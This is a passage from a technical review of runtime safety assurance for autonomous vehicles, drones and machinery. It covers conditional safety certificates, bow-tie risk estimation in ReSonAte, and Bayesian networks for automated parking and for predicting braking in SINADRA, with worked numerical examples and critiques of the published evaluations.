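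Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, argue that exchanging guarantees is not sufficient, and that each system should carry its assurance case in a form other systems can inspect, including the reasoning from the evidence to the claims. Kelly and Wei also co-wrote the platoon paper, in which trucks do not exchange this reasoning on the road. Inspection would give the follower more information, but makers would have to reveal details that the DDI was designed to hide. It is also unclear how well software could judge another company's argument. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report that the structure of safety cases is not standardised. Researchers at their seminar disagreed about whether to run computations on the argument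 itself or treat it mainly as a way for people to communicate. For now, it seems more realistic to have an independent body examine each maker's argument beforehand.

Farm machinery already has certificates that work across manufacturers. Tractor Implement Management (TIM) lets a towed machine control the tractor. A baler, for example, can set the tractor's speed and stop it when a bale is complete. In 2015, according to Schneider and colleagues, the available products worked only for fixed pairs of machines that their makers had analysed together. AEF, an industry body for farm electronics, has since introduced a common test, which Precision Farming Dealer's *Introducing TIM* dates to December 2019. According to AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)*, a machine that passes receives a digital certificate, and the product must also meet safety standards. The tractor and implement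 check the certificate when they first connect. They also share an electronic key, which they check at every later connection, according to Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification*.

The AEF certificate records that a machine has passed a test. A ConSert would add guarantees that depend on the circumstances. In Schneider and colleagues' version, the tractor must not start moving by itself while the baler is in control, and the required reliability is higher near houses, where bystanders are more common. With a GPS position and a suitable map, the machines could offer full automation in remote fields and restrict it elsewhere. The positioning itself would have to be safe, which Schneider and colleagues assume.

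### Tests and later uses

The platoon paper demonstrates the method but reports no driving tests, simulations or error rates. The engineering company AVL, which supplied the platoon case, later took part in an evaluation of four industrial systems. Regan, Mc Caffery and colleagues report in *Quality Improvement Mechanism for Cyber Physical Systems* that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the platoon's reliability score rose from 0.43 without a runtime DDI to 0.99 with one, and its score for consistent data rose from 0.30 to 1.00.

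These numbers are weak evidence of safety. Each company's own team set its scores by expert judgement, and the companies were partners in the project that developed the DDI. The baseline is also uncertain, because AVL's reliability score without a DDI was 0.66 in the design-time comparison and 0.43 in the runtime comparison. The scores cover general qualities of software and data, not how often the platoon would keep an unsafe distance. AVL also reported a slightly longer mean notification time, which could be a disadvantage because every tenth of a second of delay adds to the safe distance.

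Later work made the certificates easier to implement. In 2021, Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos presented a tool that generates Rust monitors from ConSerts and tried it on a manufacturing robot. Fraunhofer IESE puts the generated code at about 150 lines plus 10 for each element of the certificate. A certificate with ten elements would need about 250 lines, which is short enough to review by hand. The compiler for this code was still unverified.

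In *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations*, Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025) used ConSerts to coordinate three drones. The certificates form a hierarchy. At the bottom, monitors report on satellite positioning, cameras, radio links and hardware reliability. Some of the supporting monitors use Bayesian networks. Each drone's certificate uses these reports to select one of five results: continue and accept extra tasks, continue, hold position, return to base or land at once. A certificate for the whole mission then determines whether the remaining drones can take over any unfinished work.

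In one scenario, a drone's battery overheated and its charge fell suddenly from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds. Without the new software, the drone returned to base for a replacement. With it, the drone finished its mission at about 510 seconds, and availability was 91% instead of 80%. Much of this gain came from accepting more risk. The drone continued until its estimated probability of failure reached 90%, which triggered an emergency landing just as the mission ended. Designers choose the threshold that a ConSert applies, and a safety case would have to justify using one that high over a disaster area.

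The researchers also sent one drone false messages that pulled it off course. A security monitor detected the attack, and the ConSerts then switched to a fallback that relied on another drone, which helped locate the affected one and guide it to a safe landing without satellite positioning. The paper describes the detection as immediate but gives no rates of missed attacks or false alarms.

Related research applies similar contracts inside a single vehicle. *Runtime Monitor Synthesis for Automotive Software Architectures* (2025) generates monitors from formal descriptions of what each software service in a car must provide. Grüttner and Schlender (2025) use contracts of assumptions and guarantees to check that components still work together after an update. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nitsche, Uven and colleagues, 2026) describes a European project that is developing ways to safely update software,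 upgrade hardware and reassign tasks between a vehicle's computers. In a May presentation on the project, Grüttner (2026) identified a problem much like that of the two trucks: tests apply to one configuration, so every new combination of parts needs its own tests, and an upgrade can make a vehicle less safe.

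## A simulated car: estimating the current accident rate from a bow-tie diagram

A truck's certificate can withdraw a guarantee when a sensor fails, but it doesn't estimate how likely a crash has become. Rain, a blurred camera and a busy junction may each be within the approved conditions but together make a collision many times more likely. In 2021, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues at Vanderbilt University published ReSonAte, a framework that recalculates the accident rate as conditions change. Before deployment, engineers draw a diagram of how accidents develop, and the software updates the diagram's probabilities during operation.

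### Threats, barriers and a central event

The left half of the bow-tie diagram works like a fault tree and shows the threats that can cause a central event. The right half shows the consequences that can follow. Lines run from left to right, and barriers on them represent anything that might stop the sequence.

The central event, usually called the top event, is the moment control is lost, before any accident has occurred. DASA's *Chapter 14 Annex D*, guidance from Australia's defence aviation regulator, gives the example of an engine failure, after which the crew may still recover. The guidance also requires each barrier to detect the problem, choose a response and carry it out, so a fire detector qualifies if it sets off an extinguisher but not on its own.

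The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* traces bow-ties to the British chemical company ICI in the late 1970s. They became widespread only after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, when Shell funded further research.

*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the bow-tie diagram for ReSonAte's simulated car. The two threats are a vehicle in the car's path and a pedestrian in the car's path. Each has its own preventive barrier, which depends on the cameras and the neural network that drives the car. If prevention fails, the only remaining barrier is an automatic emergency brake, which uses radar to measure the distance to the obstacle and overrides the throttle when that distance is at or below the car's stopping distance.

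### From the current state to a rate

The calculation starts from the state S = (F, e, m). F is the set of current faults, such as a broken radar. The environmental conditions, e, include rain and road type. The monitor outputs, m, include a score for how unusual the camera images are compared with the training images.

Two kinds of number depend on S. One is fᵢ(S), the frequency of threat i, which is higher at an intersection than on a side road. The other is p_b(S), the probability that barrier b works when needed. The rate of the top event is then

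λ_top(S) = Σᵢ fᵢ(S) × ∏ (1 − p_b(S))

where the product covers every barrier between threat i and the top event. In words, the software multiplies each threat's frequency by the probability that all its barriers fail, and adds up the results. To get the rate of a consequence, it multiplies λ_top by the probability that the remaining barriers fail too.

The following numbers are invented.

| | Clear weather | Rain |
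|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the car's path | 2 per hour | 2 per hour |
| Driving software fails to avoid it | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Pedestrian in the car's path | 0.5 per hour | 0.25 per hour |
| Driving software fails to avoid them | 4 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 |
| **Top event** | **0.0004 per hour** | **0.0015 per hour** |
| Emergency brake fails | 2 in 100 | 6 in 100 |
| **Collision** | **0.000008 per hour** | **0.00009 per hour** |

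In clear weather, the top event occurs 2 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0004 = 0.0004 times per hour, and the emergency brake fails in 2% of those cases. In rain there are half as many pedestrians, but the collision rate is 11 times as high because the driving software fails five times as often and the emergency brake three times as often, and these increases multiply.

At a collision rate λ, the probability of at least one collision in a period t is 1 − e^(−λt). For half an hour in the rain, that is about 1 in 22,000. The formula assumes the state stays the same throughout, so it isn't a forecast for a trip on which the rain may stop.

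### How high a rate is acceptable

The hazard analysis gives each consequence a severity class, and each class has a maximum acceptable rate. Published figures for road vehicles show how much the acceptable rate depends on severity. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) states that matching the average human driver in Germany would mean fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour. The original 2022 text of the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a hundred times lower.

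With a limit of 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, the example car may drive in clear weather, where its rate is 0.8 × 10⁻⁵, but its rate in rain is nine times the limit. Whether it should stop in rain depends on whether the limit applies to each moment or to the average. If it rains during 2% of the car's driving hours, its average rate is about 0.96 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit. The human figure is also an average over good and bad conditions, so applying it to every moment is a stricter test than human drivers face, but it protects people on the road in the rain.

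Denney and Pai describe a compromise between these two readings, which is to derive a separate limit for each set of operating conditions. In their taxiing example, the overall target is at most one aircraft leaving the side of the runway per million taxi operations. If a tenth of operations take place at dusk on a wet runway in low visibility, the limit for those conditions becomes one in 100,000. But this would leave no allowance for the other nine-tenths, so in practice engineers would have to divide the allowance among the conditions.

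### Estimating one barrier at a time

A car meets too many combinations of conditions to estimate the probabilities by testing every one. If six variables affect a barrier and each has four possible values, there are 4,096 combinations, and simulating each one 50 times would take more than 200,000 runs. Studying each value of each variable separately takes 24 cases, or 1,200 runs.

Hartsell and colleagues took this shorter route. They considered each barrier in isolation, estimated from simulated scenes how its success varied with individual conditions, and then combined the estimates. For two conditions a and b, such a combination takes the form

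p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b) / p

where p is the barrier's overall success probability. If an emergency brake works in 90% of all tests, 80% of those in rain and 60% of those with a radar fault, the estimate for rain and a fault together is 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.9, or 53%.

The formula is exact if the two conditions occur independently, both in general and among the cases in which the barrier works. If the radar develops faults only in rain, the 60% figure for a faulty radar already includes the effect of rain. The true figure for both conditions together is then 60%, and the formula counts part of the loss twice. This error is cautious because it underestimates how often the brake works, but in good conditions the formula overestimates it. If the brake works in 96% of tests in dry weather and 95% with a healthy radar, the formula gives an impossible 101%.

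Engineers can avoid part of this problem by choosing the weather and the faults independently in the simulator, which they can't do with records of real driving. They would still have to check that the effects multiply as the formula assumes, because a dirty lens may do little harm on a cloudy day but blind the camera in low sun.

Some conditions vary continuously, such as the score for unusual images in the 2022 version of the car. In the published equation, the factor for the neural network's success falls smoothly as this score rises, from 0.57 at a score of 0 to 0.33 at 20, where the detector raises its alarm, and to about 0.10 at 50. The estimate can therefore worsen both before and after the alarm.

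The result also depends on what the monitors can detect. One monitor reports a covered camera when connected black pixels fill more than 10% of the image. It was accurate on the faults in the simulation, but it would probably miss a lens covered in pale mud or snow. The software would then keep using the probabilities for a clean camera, unless the detector for unusual images reacted.

### When barriers fail together

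Multiplying the failure probabilities of different barriers also assumes that, once the state is known, the failure of one barrier does not make the failure of another more likely. Rain affects both the driving software and the emergency brake, but it does not violate this assumption in the example because rain is part of the state and both probabilities already reflect it. The assumption can fail when the state leaves out a cause that affects several barriers.

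The driving software and the emergency brake, for instance, act through the same brake pads. In clear weather the car meets 2.5 threats per hour. If it has to brake for each one and the brakes fail once in 100,000 uses, brake failures add 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, about three times the bow-tie estimate for everything else. DASA requires each barrier to be independent of the threat it guards against, so nothing powered by an engine counts as protection against losing that engine. This rule alone would not exclude two barriers that share a part. The structural causal models in the section on automated driving represent such common causes explicitly.

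### The 2021 tests

Hartsell and colleagues tested the car in 600 runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found a strong correlation between the estimated risk and actual collisions. Calculating the risk took about 0.3 milliseconds on average, not counting the monitors. That is less than 1% of the time between camera frames at 20 frames per second, the rate used in the 2022 work. The calculation is fast because it only looks up stored probabilities and multiplies them. The harder computation happens in the monitors, some of which are neural networks.

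A correlation supports using the estimate to tell riskier situations from safer ones. It is much weaker evidence that, when the calculated rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the true rate is 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻⁴. If the true rate were 10⁻⁵, 600 one-hour runs would have less than a 1% chance of producing any collisions. A test with enough collisions to analyse therefore has to use far more dangerous conditions than any regulator would accept, and the accuracy of the low rates then depends on the multiplication of probabilities in the diagram. The probabilities and the collisions also both came from simulation. If simulated pedestrians step into the road less often than real ones, the estimate and the test result will agree, but both will be too low.

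ReSonAte was also applied to a simulated unmanned underwater vehicle. The calculation was the same, but such a vehicle has its own threats, barriers and probabilities, so the success of the car's estimates is little evidence of how accurate the underwater ones are.

### Searching for dangerous scenes

Estimating how often a barrier fails requires scenes in which it is likely to fail, and ordinary simulated driving contains few. Ramakrishna and colleagues used the ReSonAte estimate to search for such scenes. They added this estimate to a score for traffic violations and called a scene high-risk if the total exceeded the 95th percentile for earlier scenes. Two new search methods used the results of previous scenes to choose the next ones.

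| Method | High-risk scenes out of 250 | Scenes completed in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 56% | 49 |
| Random search | 66% | 47 |
| Halton sequence (evenly spread samples) | 71% | 51 |
| Random search that explores around risky scenes | 83% | 46 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 92% | 19 |

Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the earlier results, found the largest share of high-risk scenes. But it was so slow that, at these percentages, it would find about 17 an hour, compared with 38 for the improved random search.

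The high-risk scenes produced few actual violations. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute this to a well-trained neural network and an effective emergency brake. That explanation is only partly convincing. The bow-tie already includes both as barriers, so their good performance should have lowered the estimate. The definition of high risk may explain more, since a scene can be riskier than 95% of earlier scenes and still be unlikely to end in a collision.

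The search also showed that the car was vulnerable at dusk in heavy rain, so the researchers retrained the neural network with 50 high-risk scenes. Violations then occurred in 6 of 80 test scenes, down from 11, although the car still ran red lights. Such retraining also changes how often the barriers work, so engineers would have to re-estimate the probabilities before relying on the bow-tie.

### From the estimate to a decision

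In a safety case, the estimate is evidence for or against a claim such as "the collision rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour in the present conditions". *Safety Assurance Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* (Hartsell, 2021) describes using it to re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically during operation. When the estimate rises above the limit, the argument no longer supports the claim, even if every component is working as specified.

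A low estimated rate may rest on very few simulations, so confidence in the claim must be assessed separately. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) presents a way to update that confidence as evidence for and against a claim arrives, and proposes combining the result with risk calculations like Denney and Pai's.

ReSonAte left the choice of response for later. If the estimate is above the limit, a car could slow down, take a quieter road, hand over to a more cautious controller or stop, but the current rate alone doesn't show which of these would help. To find out, the software has to calculate the rate under each option. If slowing down in the rain halved the failure probability of every barrier in the example, the collision rate would fall by three quarters to 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is still more than twice the limit. The car would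 also have to find a road with fewer threats, or park until the rain stops.

*Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a Vanderbilt doctoral dissertation, adds this step to the framework, so that the system detects a broken assumption, assesses the risk and selects a control action. In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) tested one form of it in CARLA. Their car could switch between a fast neural-network controller and a slower autopilot that served as the safety controller. They replaced the bow-tie with a neural network, trained on 111,800 simulations per controller, that predicted each controller's speed and likelihood of collision.

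Switching to the autopilot had to be quick, so the software just compared the two controllers' immediate scores. Switching back was less urgent, so before each decision the software simulated 500 possible futures, with changes in weather, traffic and faults. It didn't allow a switch back at intersections or roundabouts.

On one track, the car that could switch both ways between the fast controller and the autopilot took a median of 362 seconds, compared with 565 seconds for a car that could switch to the autopilot but never back. The fast controller alone took 291 seconds, but with a clearly worse safety score. On another track, the autopilot finished none of its 30 runs, even with no sensor faults. Because the autopilot was the fallback, a correct risk estimate and a prompt switch would not have been enough there. When Luo and colleagues permanently covered the central camera, the car that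 could switch both ways failed to finish that track in 6 of 30 runs.

Denney and Pai are wary of trading safety against performance depending on the situation. They think a safety case should always cover a design that allows for the worst credible effects, and that adjusting the margins during operation may be the start of practical drift. Their objection is strongest when a low estimate lets a car drive faster or closer than its approved design allows. If the estimate can only add restrictions, an error may stop the car unnecessarily or fail to prevent a danger that the approved design already had to handle, but it doesn't remove any protection.

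### The restriction to linear chains

Hartsell and colleagues restricted their calculation to linear chains of events, in which a threat leads to the top event and the top event leads to a consequence unless a barrier stops the chain. This restriction keeps the calculation short and the diagram easy to review, but it makes some accidents hard to represent.

Some accidents require two threats at once. A parked van and a child on the pavement may each be harmless, but a child stepping out from behind the van may not be. DASA advises merging the two into a single threat. That works for a few known combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and engineers need a frequency for each one.

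Barriers can also cause harm. In the bow-tie, a path ends when the emergency brake works, but a sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision. In the clear-weather example, the emergency brake works about 3.9 times in 10,000 hours. If one in a hundred of those stops caused a rear-end collision, the total accident rate would rise from 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the car would no longer meet its limit in good weather. The engineers could draw a second bow-tie for rear-end collisions, but its threat frequency would depend on how often the brake in the first one operates, and the linear calculation doesn't link the two.

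Denney and Pai's bow-ties allow intermediate events and let each barrier have its own bow-tie. This explains in more detail why a barrier fails, but not what happens when its success creates a new danger. Krishna, McGrath and colleagues, in *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, reject the idea that bow-ties are valuable only if accidents follow linear chains. They are describing a qualitative method, in which the diagram helps people see which barriers exist and what weakens them, even if the real events are more complicated than the diagram shows. But when software multiplies numbers along the diagram's lines, a missing connection makes the result wrong.

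Later methods use more flexible models. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, estimate risk with a hidden Markov model, which represents a system moving between states that a monitor can infer only from its observations. The model can include loops, such as a car that brakes, recovers and gets into trouble again. They learn the model from the system and keep refining it by testing whether it matches the system's behaviour. In their experiments, the monitors performed well, particularly against those that relied on collected data alone. But a learned model is harder for a reviewer to check line by line than a bow-tie with three barriers. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) keeps a diagram that people can read but turns its chain of events into a Bayesian network.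 The next section follows this approach in automated parking.

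## Automated parking and following: Bayesian networks that update confidence

A bow-tie calculation multiplies probabilities along separate lines, which makes shared causes hard to include. In a Bayesian network, a cause such as fog can have arrows to everything it affects. Researchers in Germany have built such networks for two driving tasks. One updates confidence in a self-parking car's obstacle detector. The other is part of SINADRA, software that can predict whether the driver ahead is about to brake.

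Radouane Bouchekir and Michell Guzman Cancimance, of the Munich research institute fortiss, present the Bayesian network for automated parking in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. The driver leaves the car in a handover area, and software plans a path to a free space and follows it. A neural network detects obstacles, and an emergency brake activates when an obstacle is within a critical distance. The safety requirement is that a moving car must not collide with a pedestrian. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) had already built an assurance case for this system in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, but it lacked a measure of confidence in its evidence, which the Bayesian network is meant to provide.

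### From abilities to numerical limits

Four steps come before the network:

1. An ability graph breaks the driving task down into abilities and links each to the conditions it needs. "Detect obstacle", for example, depends on the weather, the angle of the sun, the lighting and the layout of the site.
2. A hazard analysis starts from a failure, such as not detecting an object adequately, and builds a causal chain around it. Before the failure, an object is present and the detector has to find it. Afterwards, the car has to brake and may collide. Engineers list the conditions that affect each event, such as sun angle for detection and road surface for braking.
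3. A fault tree traces the hazard back to events that need no further breakdown.
4. Engineers give the conditions numerical limits, so that sensor readings can be sorted into bands. Rain is heavy from 0.77 centimetres per hour, and fog is in the worst of five bands when visibility is below 60 metres.

Some of the bands are too coarse for a car park. Any speed up to 31 km/h counts as low, so the network would treat 5 km/h and 30 km/h alike, although the braking distance at 30 km/h is 36 times as long.

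Engineers can refine the limits with a decision tree, which learns if-then rules from simulated drives. Somebody has to review these rules, because the published ones contradict each other. For the same range of lighting, visibility and sun angle, one rule excludes every speed above 43.79 km/h, while another accepts speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is not too much rain. An upper limit may be missing from the first rule as printed. Even with that limit, the car could drive at 40 or 60 km/h but not at 50, which looks more like a chance pattern in the simulations than a real hazard.

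### Turning gates into probability tables

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance convert the tree into a network by turning each event into a node and each causal link into an arrow. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows leading to it. Every node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. For a gate, the table needs only zeros and ones. Suppose a car has a camera and a laser scanner, and either can miss a pedestrian.

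| Camera misses | Scanner misses | Probability that both miss (AND) | Probability that at least one misses (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Engineers can replace a 1 with, say, 0.95 if the causes usually but not always produce the effect.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe the AND gate differently, as the product of the probabilities of its inputs. As with the bow-tie's barriers, that is correct only if the inputs are independent. Suppose it is foggy 10% of the time, and each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 100 in clear air and 20 in 100 in fog. Each sensor misses 2.9% on average, so the product gives a 0.08% probability that both miss. But the misses tend to coincide in fog, so the correct figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.41%, almost five times as high. A network with the table above and arrows from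 fog to both sensors gives this figure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats modelling such common causes as essential to a risk assessment.

### A posterior worked by hand

A posterior is the probability of something after taking the observations into account. For a query q and evidence e, it is

P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e)

where P(q, e) is the probability that both are true. The following network has three yes/no nodes in a row, with invented numbers. Fog affects whether the detector is reliable, and its reliability affects whether it detects a pedestrian in time to stop safely.

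| | Fog | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| How often this weather occurs | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Detector is reliable in this weather | 0.60 | 0.95 |

A reliable detector achieves safe detection with probability 0.99, and an unreliable one with probability 0.70. If the car's sensors report fog, the calculation is:

- P(safe, fog) = 0.10 × (0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.70) = 0.0874
- P(fog) = 0.10
- P(safe | fog) = 0.0874 / 0.10 = 0.874

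In clear weather, the same calculation gives 0.976.

The network also supports inference from effects to causes. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in the fog and the laser scanner reveals the mistake. The probability that the detector is reliable then falls from 0.60 to about 0.05, calculated as 0.60 × 0.01 / (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.30). If whatever made it unreliable persists, the probability of safely detecting the next pedestrian drops to about 0.71.

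If the visibility sensor fails, the network falls back on its average confidence over all weather, which is 0.965. A sensor failure in fog would therefore raise confidence from 0.874 to 0.965. The delivery robot avoided this problem by treating a missing report as a refusal. Designers could similarly make a Bayesian network assume the worst weather whenever the sensor stops reporting.

### Confidence in three pieces of evidence

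The parking network attaches its results to the evidence in the safety case. In the GSN diagram, three circles labelled Sn8.1, Sn9.1 and Sn11.1 refer to evidence about the detector's training data, robustness and testing. A network at each circle calculates how much confidence to place in that evidence under present conditions. Even confidence in the training data can reasonably vary with conditions, because the data may include many sunny scenes but few foggy ones.

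One input for the training data is the number of relevant scenes divided by the total number of samples. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use this to measure coverage, but it is a weak measure. If 400 of 2,000 images show relevant scenes, the value is 0.2. Adding 2,000 images of empty parking spaces halves the value, although no relevant scenes have been removed. Replacing the 400 scenes with 400 copies of a single scene would leave the value unchanged.

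The Bayesian network for robustness includes the detector's own uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a neural network, normally only during training. If it stays on during operation, the detector can process the same image repeatedly and give different answers. Twenty runs that all score a shape between 0.90 and 0.94 as a pedestrian indicate low uncertainty, while scores from 0.30 to 0.95 indicate high uncertainty. This estimate is one node in the Bayesian network, alongside data completeness and operating conditions. However, the runs share the same training, so they may all make the same mistake. They also take time, which matters if the car is moving.

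The third network combines this model uncertainty with the results of tests that compare the detector's output against the correct answers. The test images need a separate check for completeness, because a high score on unrepresentative images is little evidence of safety.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance intend the three confidence values to feed into the overall safety argument, but they give no rule for combining them. Multiplying them would be wrong, because all three depend on the same weather and the third already includes the model uncertainty from the second.

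### What the parking demonstration tested

The researchers implemented the method in a tool called Open-DSC. Users can build the ability graph and causal chain with the tool, and can edit the probability tables by hand or fill them from simulations. Open-DSC stores the operating conditions, safety argument and network in a shared formal vocabulary, so software can check them for consistency and trace a probability back to the hazard behind it.

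The runtime demonstration used a car with a camera and a laser scanner in the CARLA simulator, while a script changed the weather. The Bayesian network calculated confidence values from the weather, road type and speed. This shows that the calculation can run alongside a simulated car. The study does not compare the confidence values with the detector's actual errors, count accidents or set a value below which the car must stop. *ReSonAte* (2021) went further and compared the estimated likelihood of a collision with the collisions that occurred in its tests.

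A natural next step would be to test the network's calibration. The researchers could take the simulated moments at which the network assigned a probability of about 90% to safe detection, and check whether the detector succeeded in about 90% of them. They would need to test each condition separately, since overconfidence in fog and underconfidence in sunshine could cancel out. A rule for permitting manoeuvres would need a further test that counted the dangerous manoeuvres it allowed and the safe ones it refused.

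### Predicting that the car ahead will brake

Reich and Trapp (2020) proposed SINADRA, short for situation-aware dynamic risk assessment, as an alternative to designing for the worst case in every situation. It assesses the risk from other road users. Many earlier methods predict another vehicle's behavior from its movement alone, so they can respond only after its driver has started to brake. A human driver may expect the braking sooner, for example because a pedestrian is approaching a crossing. SINADRA uses a Bayesian network to account for such causes.

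Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned the concept into open-source software with four stages. For a car following another towards a crossing, they might work as follows:

1. Situation detection recognises that the car is following another vehicle towards a crossing.
2. The Bayesian network uses the observed causes, such as the pedestrian, to estimate how likely the driver ahead is to continue, slow down or brake hard.
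3. The software generates a range of possible trajectories, weighted by these probabilities.
4. It assesses the risk that the trajectories pose to the following car.

The researchers demonstrated the software in CARLA by estimating the risk that the car ahead would brake. An invented example shows what such an estimate can and cannot justify. Two cars travel at 15 m/s, 15 metres apart. The following car takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s², they do not collide. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the following car would need a gap of 17 metres to stop in time, so it hits the car ahead at about 19 km/h.

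Suppose the probability of such hard braking in the next five seconds is 1 in 50 near the crossing and 1 in 10,000 on an open road. The car has reason to drop back before the crossing, but keeping the 15-metre gap on the open road is harder to justify. An hour contains 720 five-second periods, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 means about 0.07 collisions per hour, roughly 7,000 times the rate of 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour cited earlier for the average German driver. To match that rate, hard braking would have to occur in fewer than 1 in 72 million periods, and checking that would take far more than 100,000 hours of driving records. Such a network, like the bow-tie estimate, is therefore safer to use for adding distance than for reducing it.

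In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) call the 2021 software a proof of concept. They acknowledge that risk monitors of this type may not meet the integrity levels that safety standards require, and they keep a conventional last layer of protection beneath the monitors. They consider ConSerts much easier to bring up to those levels, since engineers can develop their simple logic with ordinary safety methods.

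### What later work with SINADRA measured

*Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) connected a Bayesian network to a controller, which brings it closer to a rule for permitting actions. The network estimates how another road user will behave, and the controller chooses a movement that keeps the probability of breaking a safety constraint below a set limit. If the car breaks a constraint anyway, an emergency braking assistant takes over. The car drove less cautiously without additional safety violations.

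This is evidence for the combination of network, controller and emergency brake. We can infer little from it about whether the network's probabilities were accurate, because the emergency brake was there to handle the consequences of wrong ones. The paper also suggests that the manufacturer, or possibly the customer, could adjust how often the emergency brake intervenes. A safety case would then have to cover every available setting.

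In a warehouse project with Hitachi, Fraunhofer IESE predicted that robots would spend 20% less time moving when people and robots travel in similar directions. This figure measures efficiency, not accident reduction. The network can use a worker's current task or earlier movements at the same spot to estimate whether the worker will step into a robot's path. Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023) quotes the project manager as saying the approach works very well in simple environments like warehouses, while the team was still adapting it to complex traffic. The release calls the networks "causal", a description the next section examines more strictly.

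The search-and-rescue drones described earlier use SINADRA differently. When a drone's person detector is uncertain, the network estimates how serious it would be to have missed someone. If the estimated severity is high, the drone scans the area again; otherwise, it moves on. Nikolaou and colleagues report a search accuracy of 99.8%, but the drones used SINADRA alongside other monitoring tools, so the figure does not isolate its contribution.

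### Probabilities set by experts

In the parking study, experts supply most of the initial probabilities, and engineers can update them later from simulations or operating data. An expert's estimate can decide whether the car has to stop. In the three-node example, the detector is reliable in fog with probability 0.60, which gives a 0.874 probability of safe detection. If another expert chose 0.80, the result would be 0.932. With a minimum of 0.90, the same car in the same weather would have to stop under the first estimate but could continue under the second.

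As with the simulated car, the number of combinations is a problem. The parking study divides rain into three bands, fog into five, snow into three, surrounding light into five, vehicle lighting into two and speed into three. A single node with all six conditions as parents would need 1,350 rows in its table, too many for any expert to fill in reliably.

Intermediate nodes make the task manageable. If one yes/no node summarises the weather and another summarises the lighting, the three tables need 45, 10 and 12 rows. But these summaries lose information. For example, headlights help on a clear night but can dazzle the camera in thick fog, and a network that reduces the weather to "good" or "bad" cannot account for the difference between fog and snow in its lighting estimate. Engineers have to decide which of these interactions are important enough to keep.

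Learning the tables from recorded traffic reduces the guesswork. Schneider and colleagues cite work that used highD, a collection of motorway recordings, to build a SINADRA network for predicting lane changes. Such data contain many examples of common behaviour but few of the sudden braking that matters most for safety. Engineers may still need expert estimates for sudden braking, and a cautious safety case would use the least favourable estimate that the experts consider plausible.

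### Confidence in an argument and the probability of an accident

The chance of hitting someone depends partly on how often pedestrians step into the car's path, so 87% confidence in the detector does not mean a 13% chance of a collision. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 200 trips in a quiet, foggy car park and once in 4 trips in a busy, clear one. With the probabilities calculated above, the detector would fail to detect a pedestrian safely about 0.6 times per 1,000 trips in the foggy car park and about 6 times in the clear one. The risk is ten times as high in the clear car park, even though confidence in the detector is higher there. Whether those failures injure anyone depends on the car's speed, the brakes and whether the pedestrian moves away.

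To estimate harm, the network would also have to include these later events. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses a Bayesian network this way during design and compares the remaining risk with a tolerated level. It also allows for dependence between how well a vehicle tracks other road users and how badly a collision would injure them. A motorcyclist, for example, may be both harder to track and easier to injure.

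Confidence can also change when the risk does not. If an auditor finds that the training images are labeled correctly, confidence in the evidence should rise, even though the car is no safer than before. Fog changes how well the detector works. The parking method combines both kinds of information in the same scores, so a low score could mean that conditions are bad or that engineers know too little about them. The car should slow down in bad conditions, but it may need to stay out of poorly understood ones until engineers have collected more data. Separate scores would make it clearer which response is needed.

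A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance calculate a variance along with the confidence value, but the variance of a yes/no result with probability p is just p(1 − p). A confidence of 0.874 gives a variance of 0.11 whether it comes from 20 test images or 20,000.

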